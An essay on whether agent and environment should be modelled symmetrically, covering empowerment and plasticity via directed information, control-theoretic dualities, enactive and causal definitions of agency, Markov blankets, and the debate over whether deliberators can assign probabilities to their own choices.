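Someone who saw only the three pairs of matching symbols from the first case could not tell who had copied whom. If the environment had tossed the coin and the agent had repeated the result a moment later, every transcript would have had the same probability as in the first case. The order of moves determines which direction the 3 bits are assigned to, and the modeller has to supply that order. Even then, directed information is a statistical measure. In Hadi's account, Abel was reluctant to equate a difference between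 the two directions with a difference in causation, because the statistical and causal differences can diverge once one conditions on the past.

### Empowerment and plasticity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In their version, the agent picks a sequence of actions without observing anything along the way, and its empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between that sequence and the final observation. In his 2011 thesis, Philippe Capdepuy allowed agents to respond to observations as they act, and replaced mutual information with directed information.

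Abel and colleagues keep Capdepuy's version and define plasticity by reversing the direction.

- The *empowerment* of a set of agents in an environment is the largest value of directed information from actions to observations that any agent in the set achieves there.
- The *plasticity* of an agent relative to a set of environments is the largest value of directed information from observations to actions that any environment in the set produces in it.

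If the set has only one member, there is nothing to maximise over, and the result describes how much one agent and one environment actually influence each other. Capdepuy called this actual information flow, as opposed to the potential flow that an agent could achieve by behaving differently. In the copying cases, the agent with the coin has an actual empowerment of 3 bits and a plasticity of 0, while the copying agent has an empowerment of 0 and a plasticity of 2 bits.

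Abel and colleagues also generalise directed information to run from any stretch of observations to any stretch of actions, not just from the start of the interaction. One can then ask how plastic an agent was this morning, or whether it has lost plasticity with age. In the talk that Hadi describes, Abel applied this to language models. Such a model may be highly plastic within one conversation, because its output depends heavily on what it has just read, but its plasticity would be zero over months without retraining.

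The environment emits observations and receives actions, so its empowerment is the directed information from observations to actions, which is the agent's plasticity. Likewise, the environment's plasticity is the directed information from actions to observations, which is the agent's empowerment.

| | Actions to observations | Observations to actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Name on the agent's side** | empowerment | plasticity |
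| **Name on the environment's side** | plasticity | empowerment |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the equality with poker. Each player's bets are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. If Alice has more chips, she can make more different bets. This makes her more empowered, and Bob can be more plastic because her play can affect his in more ways.

The equality also helps to explain potential empowerment. Klyubin and his colleagues intended it as a measure of the agent, but it maximises over what the agent might do, so it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. It depends on how much the environment would respond to one agent or another, which, by the equality, is the environment's plasticity.

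### A limit on the sum

By the conservation law, an agent's actual empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of interaction add up to the mutual information between its actions and observations. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence, and a sequence of k symbols drawn from a set of size s has an entropy of at most k log₂ s bits. The sum of empowerment and plasticity is therefore no greater than the smaller of

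- the number of actions times log₂ |A|, and
- the number of observations times log₂ |O|.

For three binary exchanges, the limit is 3 bits. The preprint by Abel and colleagues gives the length of an interval from a to b as b − a, which would make the limit 2 bits, and the environment that copies three coin tosses already exceeds that. Their intervals include both endpoints, so the number of symbols is b − a + 1. (Two bits is the correct limit for plasticity alone when the agent moves first, since its first action cannot respond to anything.)

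Abel and colleagues describe the limit as a tension between control and adaptation. They imagine a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has no influence on what it sees but much to respond to. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and if the mouse stays there, it never learns how the light would have changed by itself.

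An agent that has little of either capacity can gain both without exceeding the limit, and an agent at the limit can still have both. Suppose there are two binary exchanges. In the first, each side tosses a coin, and in the second, each repeats the other's toss. Each side then has 1 bit of influence on the other, and the sum of 2 bits is the most that two binary exchanges allow.

### Deterministic environments and deterministic agents

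Every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity. The agent's earlier actions determine its observations, so once we know those actions, the observations add no information about what the agent will do next.

Surprisingly, a person can respond to the weather every day and have zero plasticity. Suppose rain and sun alternate without fail, and she looks out of the window each morning and carries an umbrella only when it rains. Her plasticity is zero because the weather could not have been different.

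Abel and colleagues offer two replies. First, a deterministic environment gives the agent no alternatives to respond to, because it can unfold in only one way. Second, a variant of the measure could track how observations affect the agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. If an agent remembers only its last five observations, by the seventh step it has forgotten some of what happened, and the environment may look random to it.

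The first reply fits the definition, but it leaves out much of what people mean by adaptation. A robot might be able to learn its way around any deterministic maze. Plasticity relative to a set of environments is the largest value found in any one of them, so the robot's plasticity relative to the set of all these mazes is zero. A modeller can make it positive, without changing the robot or the mazes, by defining a single environment that picks a maze at random and then runs it. The result depends on whether the modeller treats uncertainty about which maze the robot is in as chance within the environment.

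The second reply requires more than a new target for the influence. If the umbrella-carrier's memory and choices are also deterministic, the whole history is fixed in advance and every entropy in the model is zero, including that of her memory. To get a positive value, we would have to use probabilities that represent what she expects, which are not part of the definition of the agent or the environment.

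Since the two sides have the same definition, the result also holds with the roles swapped, so a deterministic agent has zero actual empowerment in every environment. Its earlier observations determine its actions, so once we know those observations, knowing the actions doesn't help us predict the next one. Yet Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan note that every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. An agent that follows such a policy may control its surroundings perfectly in the everyday sense and still have no actual empowerment. Potential empowerment avoids this result because it depends on what other agents in the set could have brought about.

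*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) derives a method for finding the policy with the greatest plasticity in an MDP and tests it on one with two states and two actions, where the agent's actions have an effect in only one of the states. The method finds a deterministic policy that takes one action in the first state and the other in the second. This policy has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The policy with the greatest empowerment chooses actions at random in both states.

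In another test, the agent can cross a bridge into either a room where its moves have predictable results or a room where every move takes it to a random place. The agent that maximises plasticity chooses the random room, which is where the environment has the most power over it.

In an experiment that Abel presented in the talk, by contrast, a Q-learning agent played a two-armed bandit and chose at random some fraction of the time. Its plasticity was zero when that fraction reached 100 per cent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik found it counterintuitive that more exploration should mean less plasticity. Abel answered that, to explore effectively, an agent must first produce varied outcomes, which requires empowerment, and then respond to what it has learned, which requires plasticity.

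### What the equality does and does not establish

The proof that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment takes only a few lines, because both terms name the directed information from observations to actions. The equality would hold for any measure of influence, as long as the same measure was used in both directions, and it doesn't depend on any fact about agents or environments. The coin-tossing environment has 2 bits of empowerment over the agent that copies it, but calling this empowerment doesn't make the coin any more able to steer the agent.

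In the preprint, Abel and colleagues present the equality as their first finding. In the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, they say more modestly that the two concepts use the same measure "with only the direction of influence reversed", and they present the tension between the concepts as the main result. The later framing seems better, because the limit on the sum is a substantive theorem that follows from the conservation law whether or not one speaks of an environment's empowerment. The symmetry still saves some work in the proofs, as the dual does for frames. For example, they construct a pair in which the agent's plasticity reaches the limit, then obtain the corresponding case for empowerment by swapping agent and environment.

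Symmetry causes more difficulty in defining an agent. Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has both non-zero plasticity and non-zero empowerment. But in any given pair, the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so if one side meets the condition, the other does too. A person who checks the weather before taking an umbrella has plasticity, but the weather doesn't respond to her, so neither is an agent in this pair. If the weather did respond to her, both would be. The criterion distinguishes two-way interaction from one-way influence, but it doesn't identify which side of an interaction is the agent.

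In Cartesian frames, the environment controls whatever the agent observes, but it can also control things the agent doesn't observe. If a person has no window, for example, the weather controls the rain although she cannot observe it. In the loop, the same person has zero plasticity, so the weather has zero empowerment over her. The two models differ because they measure the weather's power over different things. Control in a frame is power over which world results, and the world includes the rain. Empowerment in the loop is influence on the other side's moves, so rain that nobody responds to doesn't count.

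Control and observation also have separate definitions in a frame, with a theorem connecting them, whereas the loop has a single quantity with two names.

The loop can also represent mutual responses that a single frame cannot. In a frame, the two sides cannot both observe something nontrivially. In the loop, if each side tosses a coin and then repeats the other's toss, both have 1 bit of plasticity. A frame compares complete policies, including the opening move, which an agent makes before it has seen anything. Directed information counts each move separately, so later moves can still count as responses.

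### Systems without inputs and outputs

The loop still assigns each symbol to a sender. The control theorist Jan Willems removed even this distinction in his *behavioural approach*, which he developed from the 1980s onwards. Control theorists usually describe a *plant*, the thing to be controlled, as a device that turns inputs into outputs, and a controller as a device that turns those outputs into new inputs. Willems objected that in many physical systems, the variables are not inherently inputs or outputs. A resistor, for instance, relates voltage and current without making either one the input.

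Willems defined a system as the set of all the ways its variables can evolve over time, which he called its *behaviour*. To connect two systems, we let them share variables and keep only the evolutions that both allow. One of his examples is a door with an automatic closer. The door and the closer's spring and damper each allow certain combinations of force and movement, and the door with its closer can move only in ways that satisfy both. The closer works without a sensor to measure the door's position or a signal to make it close.

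Plant and controller are then the same kind of object, and connecting them means taking the intersection of two sets, which doesn't depend on their order. An engineer still treats them differently because the plant is given and the controller is open to design, but this difference comes from the engineer's task rather than the mathematics.

This symmetry removes information about who influenced whom. In the first copying case, the agent's behaviour contains all 64 possible sequences of three actions and three observations, because a coin can produce any actions and the agent doesn't restrict the observations. The environment's behaviour contains only the 8 sequences in which every observation matches the action before it, so the intersection is those 8 sequences. If the environment tossed the coins and the agent copied each one within the same round, the two behaviours would trade places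 and the intersection would be the same. A model of this kind therefore can't define empowerment or plasticity unless we add probabilities and an order of moves.

Control theory contains another well-known symmetry, Rudolf Kalman's duality between controllability and observability, which dates from around 1960. Although it sounds like a precedent for swapping agent and environment, it concerns a single system. In its simplest form, the system has a state x, an input u and an output y:

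xₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ + Guₜ, yₜ = Hxₜ.

The matrices F, G and H describe how the state changes, how the input affects it and how it affects the output. The system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other, and observable if the inputs and outputs over time reveal the state it started in. The dual system uses the transposes of the same matrices, with G and H in each other's places:

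zₜ₊₁ = Fᵀzₜ + Hᵀvₜ, wₜ = Gᵀzₜ.

Kalman's result is that the original system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable, and observable exactly when its dual is controllable.

For example, a cart's state might consist of its position and velocity. At each step, the position increases by the velocity and the velocity increases by the input. The only instrument is a speedometer. The cart is controllable, since we can push it, let it roll and stop it wherever we like, but it is not observable, because the speedometer readings don't depend on where the cart started. In the dual system, the first part of the state never changes, the second part increases at each step by the first part plus the input, and the output shows only the second part. The dual is not controllable, since no input can change the first part, but it is observable, because subtracting the input from an increase in the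 second part gives the first part.

This calculation leaves out the driver, who reads the speedometer and decides how hard to push. Kalman's duality turns the cart's instrument into a place to push and its place to push into an instrument, which produces a different system that may not correspond to anything on the track. Exchanging the roles of cart and driver, by contrast, would leave the equations of both unchanged. The push would still be the driver's output and the cart's input, but we would now call the driver the environment.

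## The view that agency consists in an asymmetry

Someone who saw only the unlabeled equations for the cart and its driver might not know which was steering. Those who think agency consists in an asymmetry regard this as a defect. A driver does something to a cart that the cart does not do to the driver, and they think a theory of agency has to explain what that is.

### Three conditions for agency

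Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, offer an explanation from the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which starts from how living bodies maintain themselves. They complain that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "action", "perception" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They instead derive three conditions for agency from the rough idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment.

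- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system regulates its coupling with its surroundings (the way each affects the other), and the surroundings typically do not.
- *Normativity*: what the system does can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

An agent must meet all three. Barandiaran and colleagues apply them to five cases.

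| Case | Individual | Source of the interaction | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gas in a container** | no | no | no | no |
| **Cell undergoing passive osmosis** | yes | no | yes, if it benefits | no |
| **Person with a Parkinson's tremor** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Kitten getting warmth from its mother** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Bacterium swimming towards food** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

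On this view, a system must qualify as an agent, and being the side of a model under study is not enough. A modeller may well study the kitten, in which case the mother is part of the environment and the environment does the regulating.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer, because that would lead to a regress. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If agents got their boundaries in the same way, every agent would need an observer, who would be an agent in need of another observer, and so on. They therefore look for systems whose own processes determine their boundaries. They define such a system as a network in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. A living cell is their clearest case, since its reactions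 build the membrane that keeps the reactions going. The cell depends on sugar in the surrounding water, but the sugar is not part of the cell because it does not depend on the cell. They do not require the system to be alive, and allow that self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might qualify.

### Regulating the coupling

Barandiaran and colleagues object to a simpler, physical definition of the asymmetry, on which the agent is the side that gathers and uses the energy. This definition works for a cell that pumps ions against their natural flow, but they argue that it doesn't work for a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Although the wind supplies most of the energy, gliding towards a target is something the bird does.

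They also consider using statistical correlation to identify the agent as the side whose changes come first and help to predict changes on the other side. But without a large sample of nearly identical cases, statistics would hardly distinguish someone who falls off a cliff from someone who dives off it into the sea. Only the dive is an action, yet apart from a split second at the top, both are bodies falling under gravity.

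This objection also applies to directed information, which combines statistical dependence with the order of events. A model of the loop could separate the two cases by treating the diver's step as an action and the gust that blows someone over the edge as an observation, but the modeller would then have distinguished doing something from undergoing it before measuring anything.

Barandiaran and colleagues instead look at whether the agent or its environment changes the conditions of their interaction. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other. Let p be the conditions in Q that the agent can change, and T a period of time.

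dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during T

The equations for S and E have the same form, and Barandiaran and colleagues grant that the physical coupling is symmetrical. The asymmetry lies in the equation for p, which depends on S alone. While the diver stands on the cliff, the ground holds her up. A few muscle movements remove that support, and gravity pulls her down. The same movements on a beach would produce only a hop, so what she does also depends on the rest of Q. She needn't regulate anything during the fall, since the asymmetry condition requires regulation only at certain times.

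The environment can change these conditions too, as when the edge of the cliff crumbles. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that such changes are typically accidental, whereas an agent makes them systematically and repeatedly. But a tide that covers a crab's rock twice a day also changes the conditions of their interaction systematically and repeatedly. The definition excludes the tide mainly through its requirements of individuality and normativity, because the tide doesn't maintain itself and cannot fail at anything. Interactional asymmetry contributes little to the exclusion.

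The name "asymmetry" is also too strong. Two wrestlers each regulate the coupling between them, and we could represent this by adding an equation in which E changes some of the conditions. Both wrestlers are then agents, each with the other in its environment. So one side, both sides or neither may meet the definition. A kind of model that requires only one side to meet it would be formally asymmetric, but particular pairs could still be symmetric.

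The enactive tradition also treats the environment as more than a backdrop. McGann (2020), in *Convergently Emergent*, describes a principle it shares with ecological psychology, which studies how surroundings support perception and action. Both hold that agent and environment are mutual and must be studied as a single system in which neither has priority. Ecological psychologists accuse enactivists of violating this principle by neglecting the environment, while enactivists accuse ecological psychologists of neglecting the agent. Agent and environment can depend on each other without being the same kind of thing. Still, McGann makes a useful recommendation about method, to look for patterns in the whole system before assigning agency to any part of it.

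### Whether a system would adapt if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

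In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The table gives the mouse's chance of finding the cheese for these and other probabilities.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
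|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should go right at first, left if either probability changes, and right again if both do. The test is whether it switches this way once it has had a chance to learn of the change, for instance over many trials. Kenton and colleagues represent this by pairing each variable in the model with a second variable, which stands for the rule that governs the first. The mouse's choice, its position and the cheese's location each have such a rule. An experimenter changes one of the other rules and checks whether the rule for the mouse's choice changes in response.

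Rules can also change for no purpose. A new heater might shake the wall and put the thermostat out of calibration. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a check that cuts the choice off from its effects. If the mouse's choice made no difference to where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond when the cheese was moved. The shaken thermostat would lose its calibration even if nobody had connected it to the heater, so its change of rule does not count.

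Now suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who knew about the cooler would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training is over.

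We can also apply the test to the room, treating its temperature as the "action" and the thermostat as part of the world it affects. If somebody rewires the thermostat to switch the heater on in warm weather, the room's temperature will change, but the rule that relates it to the heater and the weather outside will stay the same, because that rule is physical. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar rule, the dependence of atmospheric temperature on altitude, as the classic example of a mechanism that does not respond to changes in other mechanisms.

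Taken alone, the thermostat and the room both fail, so the test shows no asymmetry between them. If the designers are included, the thermostat passes, but the room may pass too, since an architect who expected a different heating system might have chosen thicker walls. A cave with a campfire in it would fail either way. The test detects whether some process shaped a thing for the sake of its effects, which may be true of both sides or of neither.

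The test distinguishes the person with the umbrella from the weather. If umbrellas began to attract lightning, she would leave hers at home, but no change in what rain does to her would make it rain less. Defining an agent as whatever has both plasticity and empowerment would not single her out, because either both sides of a pair meet that condition or neither does.

Her advantage over the weather is a result of the test, not an assumption behind it. Kenton and colleagues start with variables and rules for everything in the model, then work out which variables are decisions. A defender of formal symmetry can accept this procedure and add only that agency is something we discover about a side, not part of the definition of a side. The method can also find the decisions but misidentify who makes them. When a person and a robot share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent,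 an error Kenton and colleagues hope to correct in later work.

### Markov blankets

The weakness of a purely symmetric boundary is easiest to see in *Markov blankets*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that shields another variable, or group of variables, from everything else in a model. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in the house. Movement or a power surge may set off the alarm, and a neighbour, Gloria, may phone if she hears it. The blanket around the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Once we know the states of those four, we learn nothing more from Gloria's call about whether anything moved.

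If I stands for what is inside the blanket, O for what is outside it and B for the blanket itself, the condition is

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B).

Exchanging I and O leaves the equation unchanged. Gloria's call and the movement each give no further information about the other. "Inside" and "outside" are names we give the two groups, and the equation would still hold if we reversed them.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used blankets to mark the physical boundary between an organism and its environment, as part of the *free energy principle*. This principle holds that any self-organizing system must minimize a particular mathematical quantity to keep up adaptive exchanges with its surroundings. They usually divide the blanket into sensory states, which the outside affects directly, and active states, which the inside affects directly. This division is symmetric, because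 exchanging inside with outside and sensory with active gives a description of the same form. The environment acts through the organism's senses, much as the agent's observations are the environment's output in the loop.

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more general objection. They use "Pearl blanket" for Pearl's original device, a tool for drawing inferences with a model, and "Friston blanket" for the supposed physical boundary. They argue that moving from the first to the second requires philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics does not supply. One of these premises has to settle which side of the blanket is the organism, because the blanket condition is symmetric.

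Their article appeared with commentaries, some of which defended a closer link between the model and the world. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenged its view of blankets. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted that drawing conclusions about reality from a merely useful model is dangerous, but replaced the sharp distinction between the two ways of reading a blanket with a continuum.

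Others were more sceptical. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", arguing that a thinker who wants to predict the results of her own actions must represent her own boundary as well as the causal structure of the world. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither Pearl's blankets nor Friston's are the right tool for settling the debate between internalism and externalism.

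Realists may well be right that some Markov blankets correspond to real boundaries, and a cell membrane is the strongest candidate. But even if the membrane is a real boundary, it does not follow that the cell on one side is an agent and the pond on the other is not. That requires a further fact, such as that the cell regulates what crosses the membrane.

### Whether the conditions hold only relative to a frame

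Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, accept conditions much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues but argue that whether a system meets them depends on how we describe it. They split normativity into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it, which gives four conditions. In their view, each condition holds only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about what counts as meeting it.

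The boundary between agent and environment is the most familiar case. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how she uses it. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues for the source of action, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes. If we leave the mouse's choice out of the model, the mouse's position on the ice becomes the decision. If we keep the choice but leave out the cheese, the position becomes the goal.

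Goals are even harder to identify. An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is also consistent with a goal that assigns every outcome a reward of zero, since every behaviour is then optimal. Behaviour alone therefore does not determine a system's goal, and an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

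Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. A fixed policy produces different actions for different inputs, so it adapts if a change in action is enough. It doesn't adapt if the rule that maps inputs to actions has to change, which is the stricter standard that the thermostat failed.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof of their claim to future work. Even if they are right, agent and environment need not be symmetric. Velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but within any one frame there is a fact about which of two trains is faster. Similarly, once we have chosen the variables for the mouse and the cheese, there is a fact about which of them adapts. Symmetry would require that for every frame in which the mouse is the agent, there is an equally good one in which the cheese is. Abel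 and colleagues claim only that many systems have at least two plausible frames that lead to different conclusions about whether the system is an agent.

They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling it a choice. Yet they suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain, following Daniel Dennett's view that some systems are most usefully understood as agents. If that works, it will favor a frame in which rocks simply roll over one in which they try to convince us that they are rocks.

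Barandiaran and colleagues could raise the regress again here by asking who chooses the frame. The regress is a problem for the view that a system *becomes* an agent when an observer treats it as one, but not for the view that "agent" is a relative term like "faster". One train can be faster than another in a given frame even when no one is there to choose the frame. Their own definition also requires a modeller to specify which processes and which coupling are in question, since it starts from "a set of processes" among which a self-sustaining network stands out, and it makes a system an agent "for a particular coupling".

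### Faster and slower adaptation

In his doctoral thesis, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Fox (2016) notes that his model has a symmetry between agent and world. The world has a state that changes in response to actions and produces observations, while the agent has a memory that changes in response to observations and produces actions. The agent differs in that its rules are to be optimized, while the world's rules remain fixed. Fox suggests, in a single sentence, that the part of a closed system that adapts on the shorter timescale can be thought of as an agent with respect to the rest, which would make the difference between agent and world one of degree.

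This view seems right for many pairs. A household that reprograms its thermostat every season is an agent with respect to walls that stay the same for decades. The view also explains why one thing can be both agent and environment. A legislature that revises its laws every few years is part of the environment for firms that revise their plans every month, and an agent with respect to the coastline it protects.

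The criterion is less convincing for games. If Sarah and Steven adapt to each other equally quickly, neither is an agent with respect to the other. If Sarah adapts slightly faster, Steven counts as her environment, but not the reverse. They can't each adapt faster than the other, so they can't both be agents with respect to each other. Although the criterion treats the difference between agent and environment as one of degree, it implies a stricter asymmetry than the account of Barandiaran and colleagues, which allows both wrestlers to be agents.

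It also depends on a prior account of adaptation. A hinge may rust and behave differently within a month, while the person who oils it keeps the same habits for years. The hinge changes faster, but it doesn't adapt. To exclude it, we would need something like the test of Kenton and colleagues, which already separates the hinge from the person without comparing speeds.

### The argument from a movable boundary

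Several of these examples depend on where the boundary between agent and environment lies, and one of the main arguments for symmetry is that this boundary can move. Bohr's stick, for example, can belong to the person or to her surroundings. According to this argument, if anything on one side could equally have been on the other, then we must be able to say of the environment whatever we can say of the agent, so a model should define both in the same way.

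Fox moves an agent's entire memory into the world, which gives us a precise case to test this on. Suppose the umbrella-carrier decides what to do by consulting a diary of recent weather. We can count the diary as her memory or as an object in the world. If we count it as an object, her observation each morning includes the latest entry as well as the sky, and her action includes writing a new entry as well as taking or leaving the umbrella. She then has no memory and responds only to what is in front of her. She loses nothing by this, because she can read the whole diary and write whatever she likes in it.

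Fox uses the move to turn planning with memory into planning without memory in a larger world. As can happen with externalizing and internalizing, moving the solution back takes some care. His original model requires the action to be chosen from the memory alone, but the new policy chooses the action and the memory entry together, so he has to relax that condition or store the action in the memory too.

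The diary needs a description that works whether it is counted as part of the agent or part of the environment, and a set of possible entries with a rule for how they change provides one. But other concepts stay on their own side when the diary moves. Fox still optimizes the agent's rules and takes the world's as given, and the person still decides what to write in the diary.

The argument therefore rests on a confusion between what is true of a part and what is true of the side it is on. When a border town passes from a kingdom to a republic, both countries need a way to record its streets and taxes, but they don't need the same form of government.

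A defender of symmetry might answer that some of the parts that move are themselves agents. Jack can be on a team with Kate or part of her environment, and a model that includes his preferences should be able to include them in either position. This does rule out a model that allows no preferences anywhere in the environment. But it requires only that an environment can *contain* someone with preferences. Kate's environment consists of Jack and Luke, who may want opposite things, and moving Jack there doesn't give the two of them a joint preference.

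Someone who believes in the asymmetry can let the modeller draw the line between agent and environment anywhere, provided the modeller repeats the test for agency each time the line moves. If every part can move across the line in either direction, enough moves will swap the two sides completely. Each part will have a description at every step, but the system on the agent's side may stop being an agent. For example, a thermostat together with its designers passes the test of Kenton and colleagues, but the thermostat alone fails it once we move the designers to the environment.

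## Whether one's own choices should carry probabilities as states do

Putting probabilities only on the weather breaks the formal symmetry of a Cartesian frame. One way to restore it is to put probabilities on the agent's options as well. Suppose the driver gives rain a probability of 0.2 and has taken the seaside road on half of her past trips. Philosophers disagree about whether she, or any agent, can accept a probability for her own choice, such as 0.5 for taking the seaside road today, while she is still making up her mind.

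Isaac Levi denied that one's own choices should carry probabilities as states do, with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim. On the weak thesis, someone who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. The strong thesis concerns only the choice she is making now. If she is driving and deciding whether to take the seaside road, her passenger may estimate how likely she is to take it, and she could have done so herself the evening before.

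If she has no probability for her own choice, she also can't have an overall probability for anything that depends on it. Suppose she thinks the passenger will complain with probability 0.8 if she takes the seaside road and 0.3 if she takes the highway. If she also gave the complaint an overall probability of 0.5, the laws of probability would fix the probability of the seaside road at (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. Under the strong thesis, she therefore can't have an overall probability for the complaint. She can keep the two conditional probabilities and her probability for rain, which doesn't depend on the road she takes.

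### The betting argument

Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong thesis in "Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model" (1977). His argument relies on a common way of measuring probabilities. We offer someone a bet that pays a prize if a given event occurs, and find the highest price she would pay for it. That price divided by the prize is her *betting rate*, which Spohn equates with her probability for the event.

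Suppose an agent is choosing between option a, worth 10 to her, and option b, worth 9. We offer her a bet, in the same units, that costs 0.5 and pays 2 if she chooses b.

| | Choose a | Choose b |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the bet** | 10 | 9 |
| **With the bet** | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Without the bet she would choose a. With it, her best option is to buy the bet and choose b. Her purchase doesn't show that she already thought b likely, because the offer gave her a reason to choose b.

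No other price reveals her probability either. Buying the bet and choosing b gets her more than 10 whenever the prize exceeds the price by more than 1, so the most she will pay is always the prize minus 1. For comparison, the table includes a bet on rain, which she gives a probability of 0.2.

| Prize | Highest price for a bet on b | Betting rate for b | Highest price for a bet on rain | Betting rate for rain |
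|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.2 |

A bet on rain doesn't affect whether it rains, so the rate at which an agent will bet on it stays the same whatever the prize. The rate for the agent's own act b depends entirely on the prize, so Spohn concluded that the agent has no probability for b.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers an agent who can bet on which of two options she will choose, where a is better than b. If a bet on a pays 2, she can buy it at any price up to 2 and lose nothing, because she can then choose a. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1, and if that is her probability, she is certain that she will choose a. But Levi holds that an option is available to someone only if she regards it as a serious possibility that she will choose it. So b is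 no longer available, and the rule "maximise expected utility" has nothing left to exclude. Levi wants rules of choice to exclude some available options, so he gives up probabilities for one's own choices. He grants that someone who kept them wouldn't contradict herself, but if she doesn't use them to calculate expected utilities, he considers them "a useless epiphenomenon".

### Which premises the critics reject

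Rabinowicz first objects that buying a bet on b is not the same as deciding on b. If the agent thinks there is only a 0.4 probability that she would follow through, buying the bet is worth 0.4 × 10.5 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 9.9, which is less than the 10 she can get by declining it and choosing a. Levi replies that someone who controls both decisions is choosing among the four cells of the first table. If she doubts that she would follow through, buying the bet and choosing b isn't one of her options.

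Rabinowicz concedes that the deliberator has no betting rates for her options, but he rejects the premise that probabilities are betting rates. He holds that probabilities measure strength of belief, and that a bet measures this strength poorly when being offered the bet changes the belief.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would avoid this interference. The agent agrees to either buy or sell a bet on b that costs 0.5 and pays 2 if she chooses b. The other party will decide whether she buys or sells, and she has no idea which it will be, so the agreement gives her no extra reason to choose b or to avoid it. If she thinks b has probability 0.4, buying has an expected gain of 0.3 and selling an expected loss of 0.3. Both have an expected value of 0 only if her probability is 0.25. An agent who judges the agreement by the worse of the two would therefore accept it only at that probability.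 Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what the other party will require, and that Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty would tell her to refuse.

In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, Joyce (2002) likewise rejects the betting model of belief. He holds that an agent's probabilities for her own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent, and that they can be useful. Liu and Price (2019) report in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce agrees "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks a person needs beliefs about her own decisions and acts to see the acts as under her control.

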